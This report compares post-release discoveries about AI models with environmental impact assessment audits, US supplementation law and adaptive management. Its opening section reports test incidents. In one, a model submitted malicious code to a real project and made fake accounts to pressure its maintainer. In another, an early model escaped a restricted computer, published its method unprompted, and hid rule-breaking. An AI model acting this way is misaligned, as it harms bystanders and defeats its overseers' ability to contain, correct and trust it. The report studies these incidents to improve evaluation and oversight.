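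If older models could have found many of these flaws, models with that capability had been in use for months before anyone paid for a search on this scale. Epoch AI leaves the question open. It thinks Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. It sees clearer advantages in Mythos Preview's lower rate of false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

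The evidence is much stronger for exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to repeat an experiment they had run on Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The task was the same, so the improvement came from the model.

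The HAWK and AES results have no such comparison. Anthropic states that language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier, which suggests that better models were essential. But its post does not report an attempt by Opus 4.6 or any other older model with the same scaffold, budget and encouragement, so we cannot tell how long the ability had been available.

A result in the system card shows why that control matters. One task asks a model to speed up a piece of code as much as possible, and Anthropic treats a speedup of 300 times as equal to 40 hours of expert work. With the standard scaffold, Mythos Preview reached 399 times and the older Opus 4.6 only 190. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427. Anyone who saw only the standard results would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.6 could not match Mythos Preview's 399.

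Mundane errors can have a similar effect. Anthropic found a software fault that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context in some tests, even if they could handle a million. About two months after releasing Opus 4.6, it retested the model, which had not changed, and updated its scores. The new scores did not change any of the company's conclusions.

### Conduct discovered after release

A model's behaviour can also surprise users and testers. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. In a July test by AISI, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The testers had left internet access on and disabled the cyber safeguards. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted.

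This showed that Mythos 5 would attack a bystander while pursuing a task. Earlier tests had already made plain that it could attack software. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real and unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

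A related model, Mythos Preview, had shown warning signs. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking an early version's alignment before staff began using it widely on 24 February, and the model passed. Further testing and use of early versions then revealed rare but serious incidents. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a restricted computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test. It did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Early versions also broke a rule and tried to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions.

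Anthropic saw no clear case of such concealment in the final version. The episode is still a reason to release models in stages, because a one-day review will usually miss behaviour this rare, while several weeks of heavy use may reveal it. Here the first users were the developer's own staff, who could report problems and help correct them before anyone else had the model.

### Which discoveries become public

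All these cases are public because someone thought them worth reporting. Anthropic describes its two main cryptographic results as the strongest it has found. It also reports much smaller improvements, less than tenfold, against three other algorithms, but does not say how many algorithms the model attacked without success.

Selective reporting can also distort costs. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found it cost less than $50, but the full search took a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings. As they point out, the $50 figure only makes sense in hindsight. The $100,000 for HAWK covers the whole process of finding that attack, but not any separate projects that failed.

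Early reports of a model's capabilities also tend to overstate them. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that staff had overlooked.

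The most important gap is that nobody counts the models that people searched without finding anything new. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year and five produce a serious late discovery. If people searched all 100 thoroughly, the rate is 5%. If they searched only ten, the rate is 50% of those examined, and the other 90 may hold similar surprises. Both situations would generate the same five news stories. AISI's tests are less vulnerable to this problem because AISI runs the same simulated attacks on successive models and publishes the failures too. But its two simulated networks cover only a small part of what a model might do.

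On the other hand, the public cases probably undercount the discoveries that matter most, because a criminal or a government that finds a new use for a released model has good reason to keep it secret. Responsible developers also publish less when a discovery could do more harm. Anthropic could publish its attack on HAWK in full because nobody was using HAWK. For the weaknesses announced in December, which affect cryptography used across the internet, the public doesn't know the method or the dates needed to work out a delay.

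## How accurate environmental impact predictions have been

Reports of late discoveries in AI models leave out models that did nothing unexpected. Auditors of environmental impact assessment (EIA) avoid this problem by starting with the predictions in a project's environmental impact statement (EIS) and checking them years later against what happened. In a British audit of 28 projects, the auditors could not check 44% of the predictions. Of those they could check, almost four-fifths were accurate or nearly so. Some other audits found large errors in the predicted size of the effects.

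### How an audit works

The auditors extract the predictions from the statement, discard those too vague to test, look for data on what happened, and compare the two. Each step affects the final percentage. Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson give a detailed example in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), the proceedings of a conference on such audits. Their group audited four British projects: the oil terminals at Sullom Voe and Flotta, the Redcar steelworks and the Cow Green reservoir.

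They counted only predictions that the natural environment would or would not change. A forecast of a chimney's emissions counted only if it included the resulting pollution levels in the air nearby. They also excluded predictions about the effects of protective measures. This left 791 predictions.

They dropped only 19 of these for vagueness, because they interpreted loose wording where they could, sometimes by asking the people who had written it. One of the 19 was a claim that "the likelihood of objectionable odours reaching local inhabitants is small".

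Other problems removed far more predictions from the audit. Many of Flotta's predictions described oil spills in particular weather, and 395 of its predictions depended on conditions that never arose. At Redcar, 160 predictions became obsolete when the developer changed the design, since a forecast of air pollution for one chimney height does not apply to another. The auditors had no usable data for another 87 predictions across the four projects. The monitoring stations around Redcar, for instance, measured pollution from all sources together, so the auditors could not isolate the steelworks' share.

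| | Flotta | Redcar | Sullom Voe | Cow Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions found | 459 | 220 | 52 | 60 | 791 |
| Too vague | 5 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 19 |
| Design changed | 6 | 160 | 0 | 18 | 184 |
| Conditions never arose | 395 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 407 |
| No usable data | 36 | 36 | 8 | 7 | 87 |
| Audited, but no firm conclusion | 5 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Accurate | 7 | 5 | 18 | 14 | 44 |
| Inaccurate | 5 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 33 |

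Of the 791 predictions, 77 received a firm verdict, and 57% of those were accurate, or 6% of the total. The 6% figure is a poor measure of the forecasters' skill, because half of the predictions concerned conditions that never occurred. But the 57% figure covers only a tenth of the predictions, and nobody knows whether the rest were equally good.

The audit also gives little evidence that formal assessment improved the forecasts. Cow Green had no impact statement, so the auditors took most of its predictions from parliamentary hearings, and 14 of the 27 they could judge (52%) were accurate. For the three projects with statements, 30 of 50 (60%) were accurate. The difference could easily be due to chance.

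### Accurate, or too vague to be wrong

Paul Culhane's paper in the same volume describes an audit of 29 American projects, ranging from dams and highways to nuclear facilities and housing. The projects' impact statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter included a number, and only one gave a numerical probability. Culhane and his team examined 239 forecasts, spread across different kinds of impact, and judged them case by case. They had adequate numerical data for only 53%. For the rest, they relied on interviews, documents, or simple checks such as whether an agency had carried out a promised measure.

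Unlike the British team, they kept vague forecasts in the audit, which makes a large difference to the result:

| What happened | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the forecast, or complicated but basically as predicted | 69 | 29% |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 | 27% |
| Not contradicted, for other reasons | 21 | 9% |
| Effect larger, smaller, disputed or not discernible | 62 | 26% |
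| Inconsistent with the forecast | 15 | 6% |
| Effect missed or badly understated | 8 | 3% |

A forecast for Paint Creek Dam in Ohio is typical of the first group. It predicted that the reservoir would separate into layers in warm months, with an upper layer 10 to 20 feet deep and no oxygen at the bottom. Regular measurements confirmed this, although the upper layer was usually closer to 10 feet.

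The second group includes a forecast for a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota. The forecast stated only that the schools had enough room for any new pupils. Enrolment at the nearest school had fallen from almost 600 to about 300, so the forecast would have been correct whether the new residents had no children or enough to double enrolment.

A bolder forecast is easier to disprove, but disproving it may take time. The impact statement for a housing estate near a firing range in Virginia asserted that "there is no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983, military police practising there hit several houses and gardens with a few dozen stray bullets. The auditors visited soon afterwards, and if they had come a few months earlier, they would have had no reason to mark the forecast as wrong.

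Some forecasts failed because of events outside the project. The US Army Corps of Engineers deepened a shipping channel near Boston, and the main economic justification was that larger tankers could use it. Fewer large tankers came afterwards, because the power station that had received most of them closed at about the same time.

Culhane called the forecasts "not inaccurate" rather than "accurate" because very few were clearly wrong, but only about a third were tolerably accurate. On his scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most accurate, promises to limit damage averaged 3.28, because agencies generally did what they had promised. Economic forecasts averaged 2.51. Forecasts about controversial impacts were among the least accurate, averaging 2.29.

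### Two different figures of 44%

*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) covers the 28 British projects, whose statements contained 865 predictions. The auditors visited sites, interviewed people and searched documents. They judged 383 predictions accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They could not audit the other 377, mainly because of missing data, vague wording and timing.

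The 383 successes are 79% of the 488 auditable predictions. Accuracy across all 865 predictions could be anywhere from 44%, if every unchecked prediction was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right. The 79% figure holds for the whole set only if the unchecked predictions were as accurate as the others. They may have been more accurate, since a vague prediction is hard to get wrong, or less accurate, if the effects that nobody measured were also the hardest to predict. The result also depends on how much error the auditors accepted as "nearly accurate".

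*Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Dipper, 1998) reports similar preliminary results from eight British projects. Of 366 predictions, 78% were qualitative and 57% were auditable. Nearly three-quarters of the auditable predictions were accurate. These projects probably belong to the same study, so they add little independent support.

Australia's first national audit, published in 1991, also produced a figure of 44%, but this was the average accuracy of individual predictions, not the share that came true. The audit covered only important predictions that were numerical and testable.

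Suppose an auditor scores each prediction by dividing the smaller of the predicted and actual values by the larger. A prediction of 20 units of dust would score 40% if the actual figure were 50. Three predictions scoring 80%, 40% and 12% would have an average accuracy of 44%, though none is exactly right. If the auditor instead counted only scores above 75% as "nearly accurate", the same three predictions would have a success rate of one in three.

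In the Australian audit, average accuracy was 33% where impacts were worse than predicted and 53% where they were as predicted or milder. On the scale in the example, 33% would mean that the real impact was three times the predicted one. Part of the gap comes from the grouping itself, because exact predictions can only fall into the second group. The averages are also uncertain, with standard errors of nine and six points respectively. Even so, the lower figure suggests that a safety margin should not be based on the average error, because the margin has to cover impacts that turn out worse than predicted.

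### Mines, mitigation and economic benefits

A simple count of accurate predictions gives a prediction about a slightly spoiled view the same weight as one about a polluted river. Studies of a single serious impact avoid this problem. The best-known example concerns water pollution from American metal mines. In *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hard Rock Mines*, Maest and Kuipers identified 183 major mines that had operated since 1975, 137 of which were subject to the national environmental assessment law. In *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*, Maest, Kuipers and colleagues reviewed the impact statements for 70 mines and compared predictions with actual water quality at 24.

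According to Earthworks, a campaign group, problems were worse than predicted at the "vast majority" of mines. It adds that regulators and companies do not correct their models after such failures. Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2008) disclose in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* that Earthworks funded their research. The funding does not make the finding wrong, but the study's 24 mines are a small part of the total and may not be typical. The study is better evidence that serious underestimates happen than of how often they happen across the industry.

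One possible cause is overconfidence in measures to prevent harm. Singh and colleagues examined 68 recent statements from seven jurisdictions. About 13 of them rated impacts both before and after such measures. In those, the writers proposed measures against 447 impacts they considered significant, and concluded that 425 of them (95%) would no longer be significant. None of the 68 statements assessed both how well the measures would work and how uncertain that was.

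This was a study of methods, so it cannot show how many of the 425 conclusions were wrong. Some measures may work very well, and the assessment process may discourage the most damaging projects before anyone writes a statement. But the finding limits what we can conclude from the good record of mitigation in the American audit, because an agency can carry out every measure it promised without achieving the promised effect.

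Errors in predicted benefits matter too, because officials weigh the benefits against the harm and can approve a project on a mistaken comparison even when the environmental predictions are sound. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the predicted and actual economic benefits of coal mines in British Columbia, and its title indicates that the benefits came later and were smaller than predicted.

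### Why were there so few surprises?

More encouragingly, the audits found few effects that the impact statements had missed. Culhane's team interviewed 120 people familiar with the 29 American projects, partly to find such effects, and found only three, two of them minor and beneficial. The audit of 28 British projects found six. EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, says complete omissions are rare but over- and under-prediction are common.

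This is fairly good evidence that assessors can list the main kinds of effect, but weaker evidence that they understand how large those effects will be. The 29 American statements mentioned 188 types of impact, and a few forecasts referred only to "environmental impacts". With lists this broad, an effect such as water pollution from mines can be much worse than anyone expected and still count as anticipated.

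Auditors may also have missed some surprises. The one harmful surprise in the American audit came from dredging in Tacoma Harbour, which stirred up toxic substances. The auditors learned of it only because later studies had found that the sediment was toxic. Slow biological changes would have been even harder to notice, since the auditors obtained numerical data for just nine biological impacts.

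Clark and colleagues identify a more basic difficulty, which is that people usually place monitoring stations where they expect an effect. If they predict the wrong location, the stations may record nothing, and the data will seem to show that no harm occurred. People might still notice a visible effect, but they may completely miss one that only statistical analysis can detect.

Some effects also appear after the period that a statement or audit covers. Singh and colleagues looked at nine statements for mines at risk of acid drainage, which can continue for decades or centuries after closure. Most covered no more than four years after closure, and only one covered a period that matched the scientific evidence. An audit five years after a project starts would miss such effects too.

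When the British auditors of the four projects looked beyond the sites, they found omissions. Most were indirect effects in other places, such as those from extracting gravel and stone for construction. A few were direct effects whose separate causes the environmental statement had mentioned but not connected. The rarity of surprises is therefore reassuring mainly for effects that are local, visible and fairly quick.

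### Predictions that can be proved wrong

Peter Duinker, another contributor to the 1987 volume, argued that forecasts should be numerical even though most will be wrong, because people can learn from an error only if they can recognise it. He compared impact forecasts with cost forecasts, which are often wrong but easy to check against the final bill. He thought a useful forecast specifies what will change, by how much, over what area and period, and how likely the change is.

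His main example was deer protection in the forests of New Brunswick, Canada. The province required logging companies to keep 60 to 70% of each wintering area under suitable tree cover. Inspectors could check whether the companies complied, but nobody had predicted how the rule would affect the number of deer, so nobody could tell whether it worked.

Culhane disagreed with Duinker's emphasis on numbers. He thought the main purpose of impact statements was to make officials consider the consequences and expose their plans to public scrutiny. The forecast about school places in St Paul was sensible, even if an auditor could hardly test it. Culhane's argument is fair when a decision would be the same over a wide range of outcomes. It is less persuasive when the decision depends on how far a result lies below a threshold, as decisions to release AI models often do.

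A developer might write that a model is "unlikely to provide meaningful help with cyberattacks". It would be almost impossible to prove this wrong. A testable version might read as follows:

> There is a 90% probability that, with any scaffold published by 30 June 2027 and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, version 2 of the model will finish The Last Ones in fewer than 10 of 20 attempts.

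If the model finishes the simulated attack 12 times, the prediction has failed. Naming the model version prevents the problem at Redcar, where the design changed after the forecast. Stating the date and budget prevents later arguments about whether the test was fair. Evaluators can also run the test whenever they choose, while the auditors at Flotta could only wait for an oil spill.

But a simulated attack is only a proxy for what matters, like tree cover for deer. A developer should therefore also predict some real outcomes, such as how many accounts it will close for attempted cyberattacks in the first six months. These predictions are harder to interpret, since a low number could mean either little misuse or poor detection.

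One failed prediction at 90% confidence proves little about a developer's judgement, so a record of many predictions is more useful. If a developer makes 20 such predictions and its confidence is justified, about two should fail. The chance of five or more failing is only about 4% if the predictions are independent, but one new scaffold could make several fail at once. A developer could also improve its record by adding easy predictions, so reviewers should score the most consequential ones separately.

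The criteria for success also need to be settled in advance, because good data do not prevent disputes about what counts as a success. Highways England (2019) describes evaluations of English road schemes one and five years after opening, and its successor, National Highways (2026), still uses a standard method to compare expected and observed impacts. Yet CPRE (2019), a countryside charity, drew "markedly different conclusions" from those evaluations than the official summaries did.

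Even testable predictions cover only the dangers someone thought to include. Precise predictions about Anthropic's published tests of Mythos Preview could all have come true without giving any warning of the attack on HAWK. To find such gaps, Clark and colleagues suggest a simple grid with a project's activities along one side and features of the environment along the other. For an AI model, the grid could list new scaffolds, larger budgets and fine-tuning along one side and dangerous capabilities along the other. The developer would have to make a prediction for every square or explain why it left one empty.

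## Monitoring and reassessment after environmental approval

Predictions about a project stay useful only if someone checks them and can act when they are wrong. Environmental regulators call this follow-up, which means monitoring a project's effects after approval, evaluating the results and managing any problems. American law also has a narrower duty, called supplementation, which requires a federal agency to reopen an environmental impact statement (EIS) if the project changes or significant new information appears. The Supreme Court considered when new information is enough to trigger this duty in two cases 15 years apart.

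### A dam one-third built

The US Army Corps of Engineers planned three dams to control flooding in Oregon's Rogue River basin. It finished Lost Creek Dam in 1977 and Applegate Dam in 1981. It completed an environmental impact statement (EIS) for the third, at Elk Creek, in 1971 and a supplement in 1980. The supplement predicted that the dam would sometimes cloud the river enough to spoil fishing, but would have no major effect on the number of fish. The Corps had built about a third of the dam by the time the dispute over it reached the Supreme Court.

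Four Oregon groups had sued in 1985, relying on two documents that the supplement did not cover. One was a set of soil maps that the groups thought implied cloudier water. The other was a memorandum by two state biologists, based on a draft study of Lost Creek Dam. The biologists warned that warming the river by one degree Celsius in January would reduce the survival of young spring chinook salmon by 60 to 80%. They also reported that 76% of the autumn run had died before spawning in 1979, and suspected that Lost Creek Dam had contributed.

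In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency must supplement its environmental impact statement if a "major Federal action" remains to occur and new information shows that the remaining action will affect the environment significantly in a way, or to an extent, that the agency has not already considered.

The Court did not want agencies to reopen an environmental impact statement for every new fact, because they would always be waiting for information that was out of date by the time they decided. But it said they must still consider new evidence after the first approval. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) is meant to stop officials from acting on incomplete information and regretting it when it is too late. Ignoring new evidence while two-thirds of a dam was still unbuilt would defeat that purpose.

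The Corps won because it had examined the evidence. State scientists had already lowered their estimate of the salmon losses to 30–40%. The Corps calculated that the new dam would usually cool the river or leave its temperature unchanged, and that the largest increase would be 0.6 degrees. It also pointed out that no similar outbreak of disease had followed the closing of Applegate Dam. Two independent experts hired by the Corps found significant faults in the draft study.

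On questions like these, judges ask only whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary or capricious". If experts disagree, the agency may rely on its own, even if a judge finds the others more persuasive. But the court must still check that the agency considered the information and gave reasons, and it cannot defer just because the agency wants the matter closed. The Court had little doubt that the Corps would have needed a second supplement if everything in the two documents had been both new and accurate.

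*Marsh* is a weaker precedent for requiring agencies to look for problems. The Corps apparently received the memorandum only after the lawsuit began, and the Court treated the biologists' failure to come forward as a reason to doubt how serious their concerns were. The agency had to take a hard look at evidence it received, but the ruling did not require it to look for any.

Even after the ruling, the Corps never finished Elk Creek Dam. A lower court had also found that the Corps had not properly assessed the combined effects of all three dams, and the Corps had not appealed that point. In 2008, it cut a notch through the structure so that fish could pass.

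### A plan already approved

The second case concerned land management, which has no construction schedule. The Bureau of Land Management runs about 23 million acres in Utah, almost half the state, under plans that set out how each area may be used. By one official estimate, 42 million Americans a year took part in off-road driving, more than double the number two decades earlier. In 1999, the Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance and other groups sued, arguing among other things that this growth was significant new information and that the Bureau had to consider supplementing its environmental reviews.

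In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument because it failed the first condition from *Marsh*. The federal action that had required an EIS was the Bureau's approval of the land plan, which was already complete. Since no action remained, it didn't matter how much the driving had increased. The Bureau would have to do a new analysis only if it amended or revised the plan.

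The groups also wanted a court to order continuing monitoring of Factory Butte, an area open to off-road vehicles, because one land plan stated that it "will be monitored and closed if warranted". The Bureau had monitored the area informally for some years. The Court refused to order a continuing programme. Judges can order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, such as issuing regulations by a deadline, but they cannot dictate what the regulations contain. A land plan is usually a statement of priorities that depends on future budgets. The Court reasoned that if judges enforced every such statement, agencies would write much vaguer plans. It left open whether a court could enforce a duty to monitor that appeared in a regulation.

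Both decisions were unanimous, but the second has attracted more criticism. Legal Planet's *The problem of stale NEPA reviews*, by a lawyer who discloses a very small role on the groups' side, argues that the decision rewards agencies for doing nothing. Its example is a set of uranium mines near the Grand Canyon, some with decades-old environmental reviews. The government doesn't have to do a new analysis as long as it leaves the old permits alone, but it does if it reopens a permit, perhaps to impose stricter conditions.

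The Court's reasoning is sensible where a new analysis could not influence any decision, but the Bureau could have closed the Factory Butte area at any time. The rule in *Norton* depends on whether an approval is still pending. It seems better to ask whether anyone can still reduce the harm, since that determines whether a reassessment is useful, but this test would be expensive to apply everywhere. Agencies keep some power over a great many things they have approved, so they could face demands to reopen nearly all of them.

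### American law since 2025

When the Court decided these cases, government-wide regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, also required supplements whenever there were "significant new circumstances or information" bearing on a proposal. The Council has since withdrawn those regulations. In *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, a memorandum to federal agencies, the Council's chairman, Scarlett (2025), explains that President Trump directed the change in January 2025 and that it took effect that April. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026. An appeals court panel had already ruled in November 2024 that the Council lacked the authority to issue binding regulations, according to the National Law Review's *Recent Years Have Seen Major Shifts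 to the NEPA Landscape* (2026).

The duty to supplement probably survives, because *Marsh* based it first on the Act's purpose and cited the regulations as support. But *Norton* described *Marsh* as interpreting the Act "in light of" the regulation, so it could be argued that the details of the duty have changed.

Each agency now writes its own procedures. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Appendix 1 Agency NEPA Procedures Template*, a non-binding model issued with Scarlett's memorandum, allows a supplement only if a major federal action remains. If the reason is new information, the agency must also decide, "in its discretion", that the information is substantial and bears on how serious the harm would be. The old wording required a supplement whenever significant new information existed. Because the template makes the duty depend on the agency's own decision, a refusal would be harder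 to challenge in court.

Under the template, agencies also should not undertake new research unless it is essential to choosing between alternatives and its cost and duration are reasonable. This is a sensible way to keep reviews short, but it leaves agencies dependent on evidence others have already produced.

Martin and Perls (2025), in *Decoding Agencies' New NEPA Procedures*, found that several agencies had closely followed an earlier draft of the template. They also noticed that the draft dropped two factors the 1978 regulations had told agencies to consider when judging whether an effect was significant: whether it was "highly uncertain" and whether it involved "unique or unknown risks". This matters for late discoveries because the effects that surprise people later were often uncertain at the start.

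Some agencies have also moved their procedures out of regulation. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) transferred most of the department's procedures to a handbook, which it can revise more quickly. The department rescinded about 80% of its earlier regulations, according to the web page *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* of its Bureau of Land Management. In December 2025, an environmental group sued over the interim version of the rule.

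The changes are uneven, however. NASA's rule, *Supplements to environmental documents* in the Code of Federal Regulations, still has the older wording on significant new information. The Denali Commission, a small federal agency that funds infrastructure in Alaska, must review any environmental impact statement more than three years old if it still has to act on the project (*Supplemental EIS*, in the same code).

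In 2023, Congress also set a time limit on relying on programmatic reviews, which cover a whole type of activity or region so that an agency can use one review when it later approves individual projects. According to Scarlett, an agency may rely on such a review for five years without further review. After that, it has to re-evaluate the analysis and its assumptions before relying on it again. The Council on Environmental Quality's template states that the five years apply only if no substantial new circumstances or information about the harm have appeared.

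Suppose an agency completes a review of geothermal drilling across a region in 2024. It can rely on that review for each new well until 2029. After that, it must check the analysis before approving another well, even if nothing new has been discovered. If researchers discover in 2027 that such wells are contaminating groundwater, the agency can no longer rely on the review automatically. But the rule applies to new approvals, so even that discovery would not oblige the agency to reassess wells already operating.

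| Rule | When the agency must look again | Does an action have to remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Government-wide regulations (rescinded) | Significant new information appears | Yes, under *Marsh* |
| Template of 2025 | The agency decides that there is substantial new information about harm | Yes |
| Denali Commission | Significant new information appears, or the statement is over three years old | Yes, for the three-year check |
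| Programmatic reviews | Five years pass, or substantial new information appears sooner | Yes, because the agency must be relying on the review for a new decision |

The Supreme Court has since become even more deferential to agencies. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), opponents of a railway that would carry oil out of Utah argued that the government should have studied the extra drilling and refining the railway would cause. The Court disagreed and told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what to analyse and in how much detail. It also held that agencies need not study the effects of projects that are separate in time or place. The ruling's direct effect on supplementation may be modest, because the case was not about supplementation and *Marsh* already required courts to defer on technical questions. But an agency that refuses to reopen a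 review is now in a stronger position, particularly if the new information concerns what other people will do once the project exists.

### Monitoring as a condition of approval

Supplementation depends on someone noticing new information. Other legal systems try to produce that information by making monitoring part of the approval itself.

Article 8a of the European Union's EIA Directive, added in 2014, requires an approval to include any environmental conditions, the measures to reduce significant harm and, "where appropriate", monitoring measures. Member states must ensure that the developer carries out the protective measures, and must set procedures for monitoring significant adverse effects. What the developer monitors, and for how long, must be proportionate to the project and its effects. The developer can use monitoring that other laws already require, to avoid duplication.

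According to the directive's preamble, one purpose of this monitoring is to identify unforeseen significant effects so that someone can take remedial action. But Article 8a does not set a level of harm at which the authority must reopen the approval, or require anyone to look for effects that the assessment never mentioned. It does require the authority to be satisfied, when it grants approval, that its conclusion about the project's effects is up to date, but this requirement does not apply after approval.

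Canada's Impact Assessment Act of 2019 is stricter about what happens after approval. If the government allows a project that went through a federal assessment, the conditions must include a follow-up programme to check whether the assessment was accurate and how well the protective measures work. The minister can also require a plan for adjusting the project as results come in.

The minister may later add or change conditions, and breaking one is an offence. However, the minister cannot use this power to reverse the decision to allow the project. Canadian law therefore lets the government keep regulating an approved mine, while *Norton* treats an approved land plan as finished. But the follow-up programme is built to verify the assessment, so it may miss a kind of harm that the assessment overlooked.

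American agencies have no comparable general duty under NEPA. The Supreme Court held, on the day it decided *Marsh*, that an EIS does not need a complete plan for reducing harm. Agencies may still monitor when they avoid writing a full EIS by promising measures that will keep the effects below the level of significance. Under the Council on Environmental Quality's template, agencies are to identify the authority for those measures and any applicable monitoring or enforcement provisions. It is reasonable to require monitoring in these cases because the decision to skip a full EIS depends on the measures working.

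### Does follow-up happen, and does it help?

Auditors of environmental predictions repeatedly lacked the data to check a forecast, which is some indirect evidence that monitoring has often been poor. England's regular evaluations of road schemes show that an agency can make follow-up routine when it builds many similar projects.

A legal duty to follow up does not guarantee that follow-up will be done well or that the regulator will learn much from it. In 2011, the Auditor General of British Columbia concluded that the province's Environmental Assessment Office was not overseeing the projects it had certified well enough to ensure that significant harm would be avoided or reduced. The office was not making sure that developers' commitments were measurable and enforceable or that responsibilities for monitoring were clear, and it was not evaluating whether the protective measures worked.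 The audit is 15 years old and covers one province, so it can't show how well follow-up works in Canada now.

The Rogue River is a better example of what follow-up can achieve. In 1974, the Corps used computer models to predict how much each dam would cloud the water. Oregon's governor later asked the Corps to suspend work on Elk Creek so that it could study the actual effects of Lost Creek Dam, which was nearly finished. In 1979, the Corps compared its predictions for Lost Creek with measurements taken after the dam began operating. They matched well enough to increase its confidence in the model, which it then relied on for Elk Creek. Monitoring one dam improved the evidence for a decision about another, though it also meant a delay.

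Monitoring was much less conclusive about the salmon. Biologists could count the dead fish in 1979, but they could not tell whether the dam had killed them. A dissenting judge in the lower court pointed out that disease from a hatchery was another possible cause. One of the Corps' experts warned that comparing the years before and after the dam was unlikely to settle the question, because many other things about a river change from year to year. Applegate Dam served as a rough comparison, but it was on a different river. A monitoring programme that records only the total harm can therefore leave the cause in dispute, and under *Marsh* the agency usually wins such disputes.

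### Adaptive management

Adaptive management is meant to connect monitoring to action. The operator measures an effect, compares it with a trigger set in advance, and changes the operation if the measurement crosses the trigger. The operator then measures again to see whether the change worked. This suits projects with uncertain effects, because approval no longer depends on getting the prediction exactly right.

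Elk Creek Dam, for example, was to have outlets at five levels so that its operators could partly control the temperature and cloudiness of the water they released. Fly-fishing becomes less successful at about 10 units on the scale the Corps used for cloudiness. The Corps expected the dams' releases to raise the river's cloudiness to no more than 13 units in late summer and early autumn, even in the worst conditions.

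An adaptive plan might have set the trigger at 8 units on two consecutive days. (The trigger is invented.) Once the river reached it, the operators would have had 24 hours to switch to an outlet with clearer water. If the river was still above 8 units three days later, they would have had to reduce the flow. The trigger is two units below the harmful level because changing the outlet takes time and may not work. An AI developer might leave a similar safety margin below a capability threshold.

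The operators of Lost Creek Dam made a documented, successful adjustment without such a trigger. The draft study of the dam had found that warmer water was reducing the survival of young spring chinook. In October and November 1984, the operators released cooler water as an experiment. The following spring, the state recorded its second-highest number of young fish, even though fewer wild adults had spawned than in any previous year on record. The state's wildlife department believed the cooler water had helped, but it also credited the lack of winter floods and the low density of spawning fish, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the change in temperature. Still, the operators had a plausible cause and a way to alter it, and they could try again the next year.

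Factory Butte is a case of failure. The promise that it would be "monitored and closed if warranted" resembled adaptive management but left out the most important parts: what the Bureau would measure, how much damage would warrant closure, and when anyone had to decide. The groups could therefore point to damage but could not show that it was enough to require closure. After *Norton*, they could not enforce the promise to monitor either. The Bureau did have the power to act. In 2006, two years after the ruling, it restricted off-road driving around Factory Butte to protect rare cacti that had protected status.

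Better drafting might have helped, but the Court's warning about vaguer plans applies here too. An agency has a reason to avoid writing a precise trigger if it knows that others can hold it to one. The Canadian approach reduces this problem because the government sets the conditions and the company has to meet them. But a company knows more about its own project than the regulator does, and may argue for triggers it is unlikely to reach.

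Adaptive management also fails if the harm is irreversible by the time anyone can measure it. Releasing cooler water the next autumn, for example, will not bring back a species that has died out. For slow effects such as acid drainage from mines, the trigger has to be an early sign, such as a change in the waste rock's chemistry, because the operator may have left by the time the river turns acidic.

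### How far the comparison with AI holds

A hosted AI model resembles a dam in operation because its provider can still change the safeguards or withdraw access, as happened with Fable 5. New information about the model can therefore affect a decision, which was the main reason for requiring reassessment in *Marsh*.

A legal duty modelled on American environmental law is less certain to apply. If the law treated the release as the regulated action, a court following *Norton* could find that the action was complete on release day, even though the provider could still change the model at any time. The same problem arose at Factory Butte. If the law instead treated operating the service as the regulated action, the duty would last as long as the service did.

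Released weights are more like a completed project, but the Bureau could still close Factory Butte to drivers, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Reassessing the model could still help other people. Measurements at Lost Creek improved the forecast for Elk Creek, and similarly, discovering a dangerous capability in one open-weight model could lead the developer to hold back the next one. The discovery could also give maintainers of vulnerable software some time to fix it.

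Environmental law's distinction between changes to the project and new information also applies fairly well to AI. New weights or new built-in tools are changes to the project, and the provider knows about them because it made them. A scaffold published by an outsider is new information. *Marsh* is a poor model for handling it, since it required the Corps to examine evidence but not to search for it. A provider with no duty to search might learn of a new technique only after someone had used it to cause harm.

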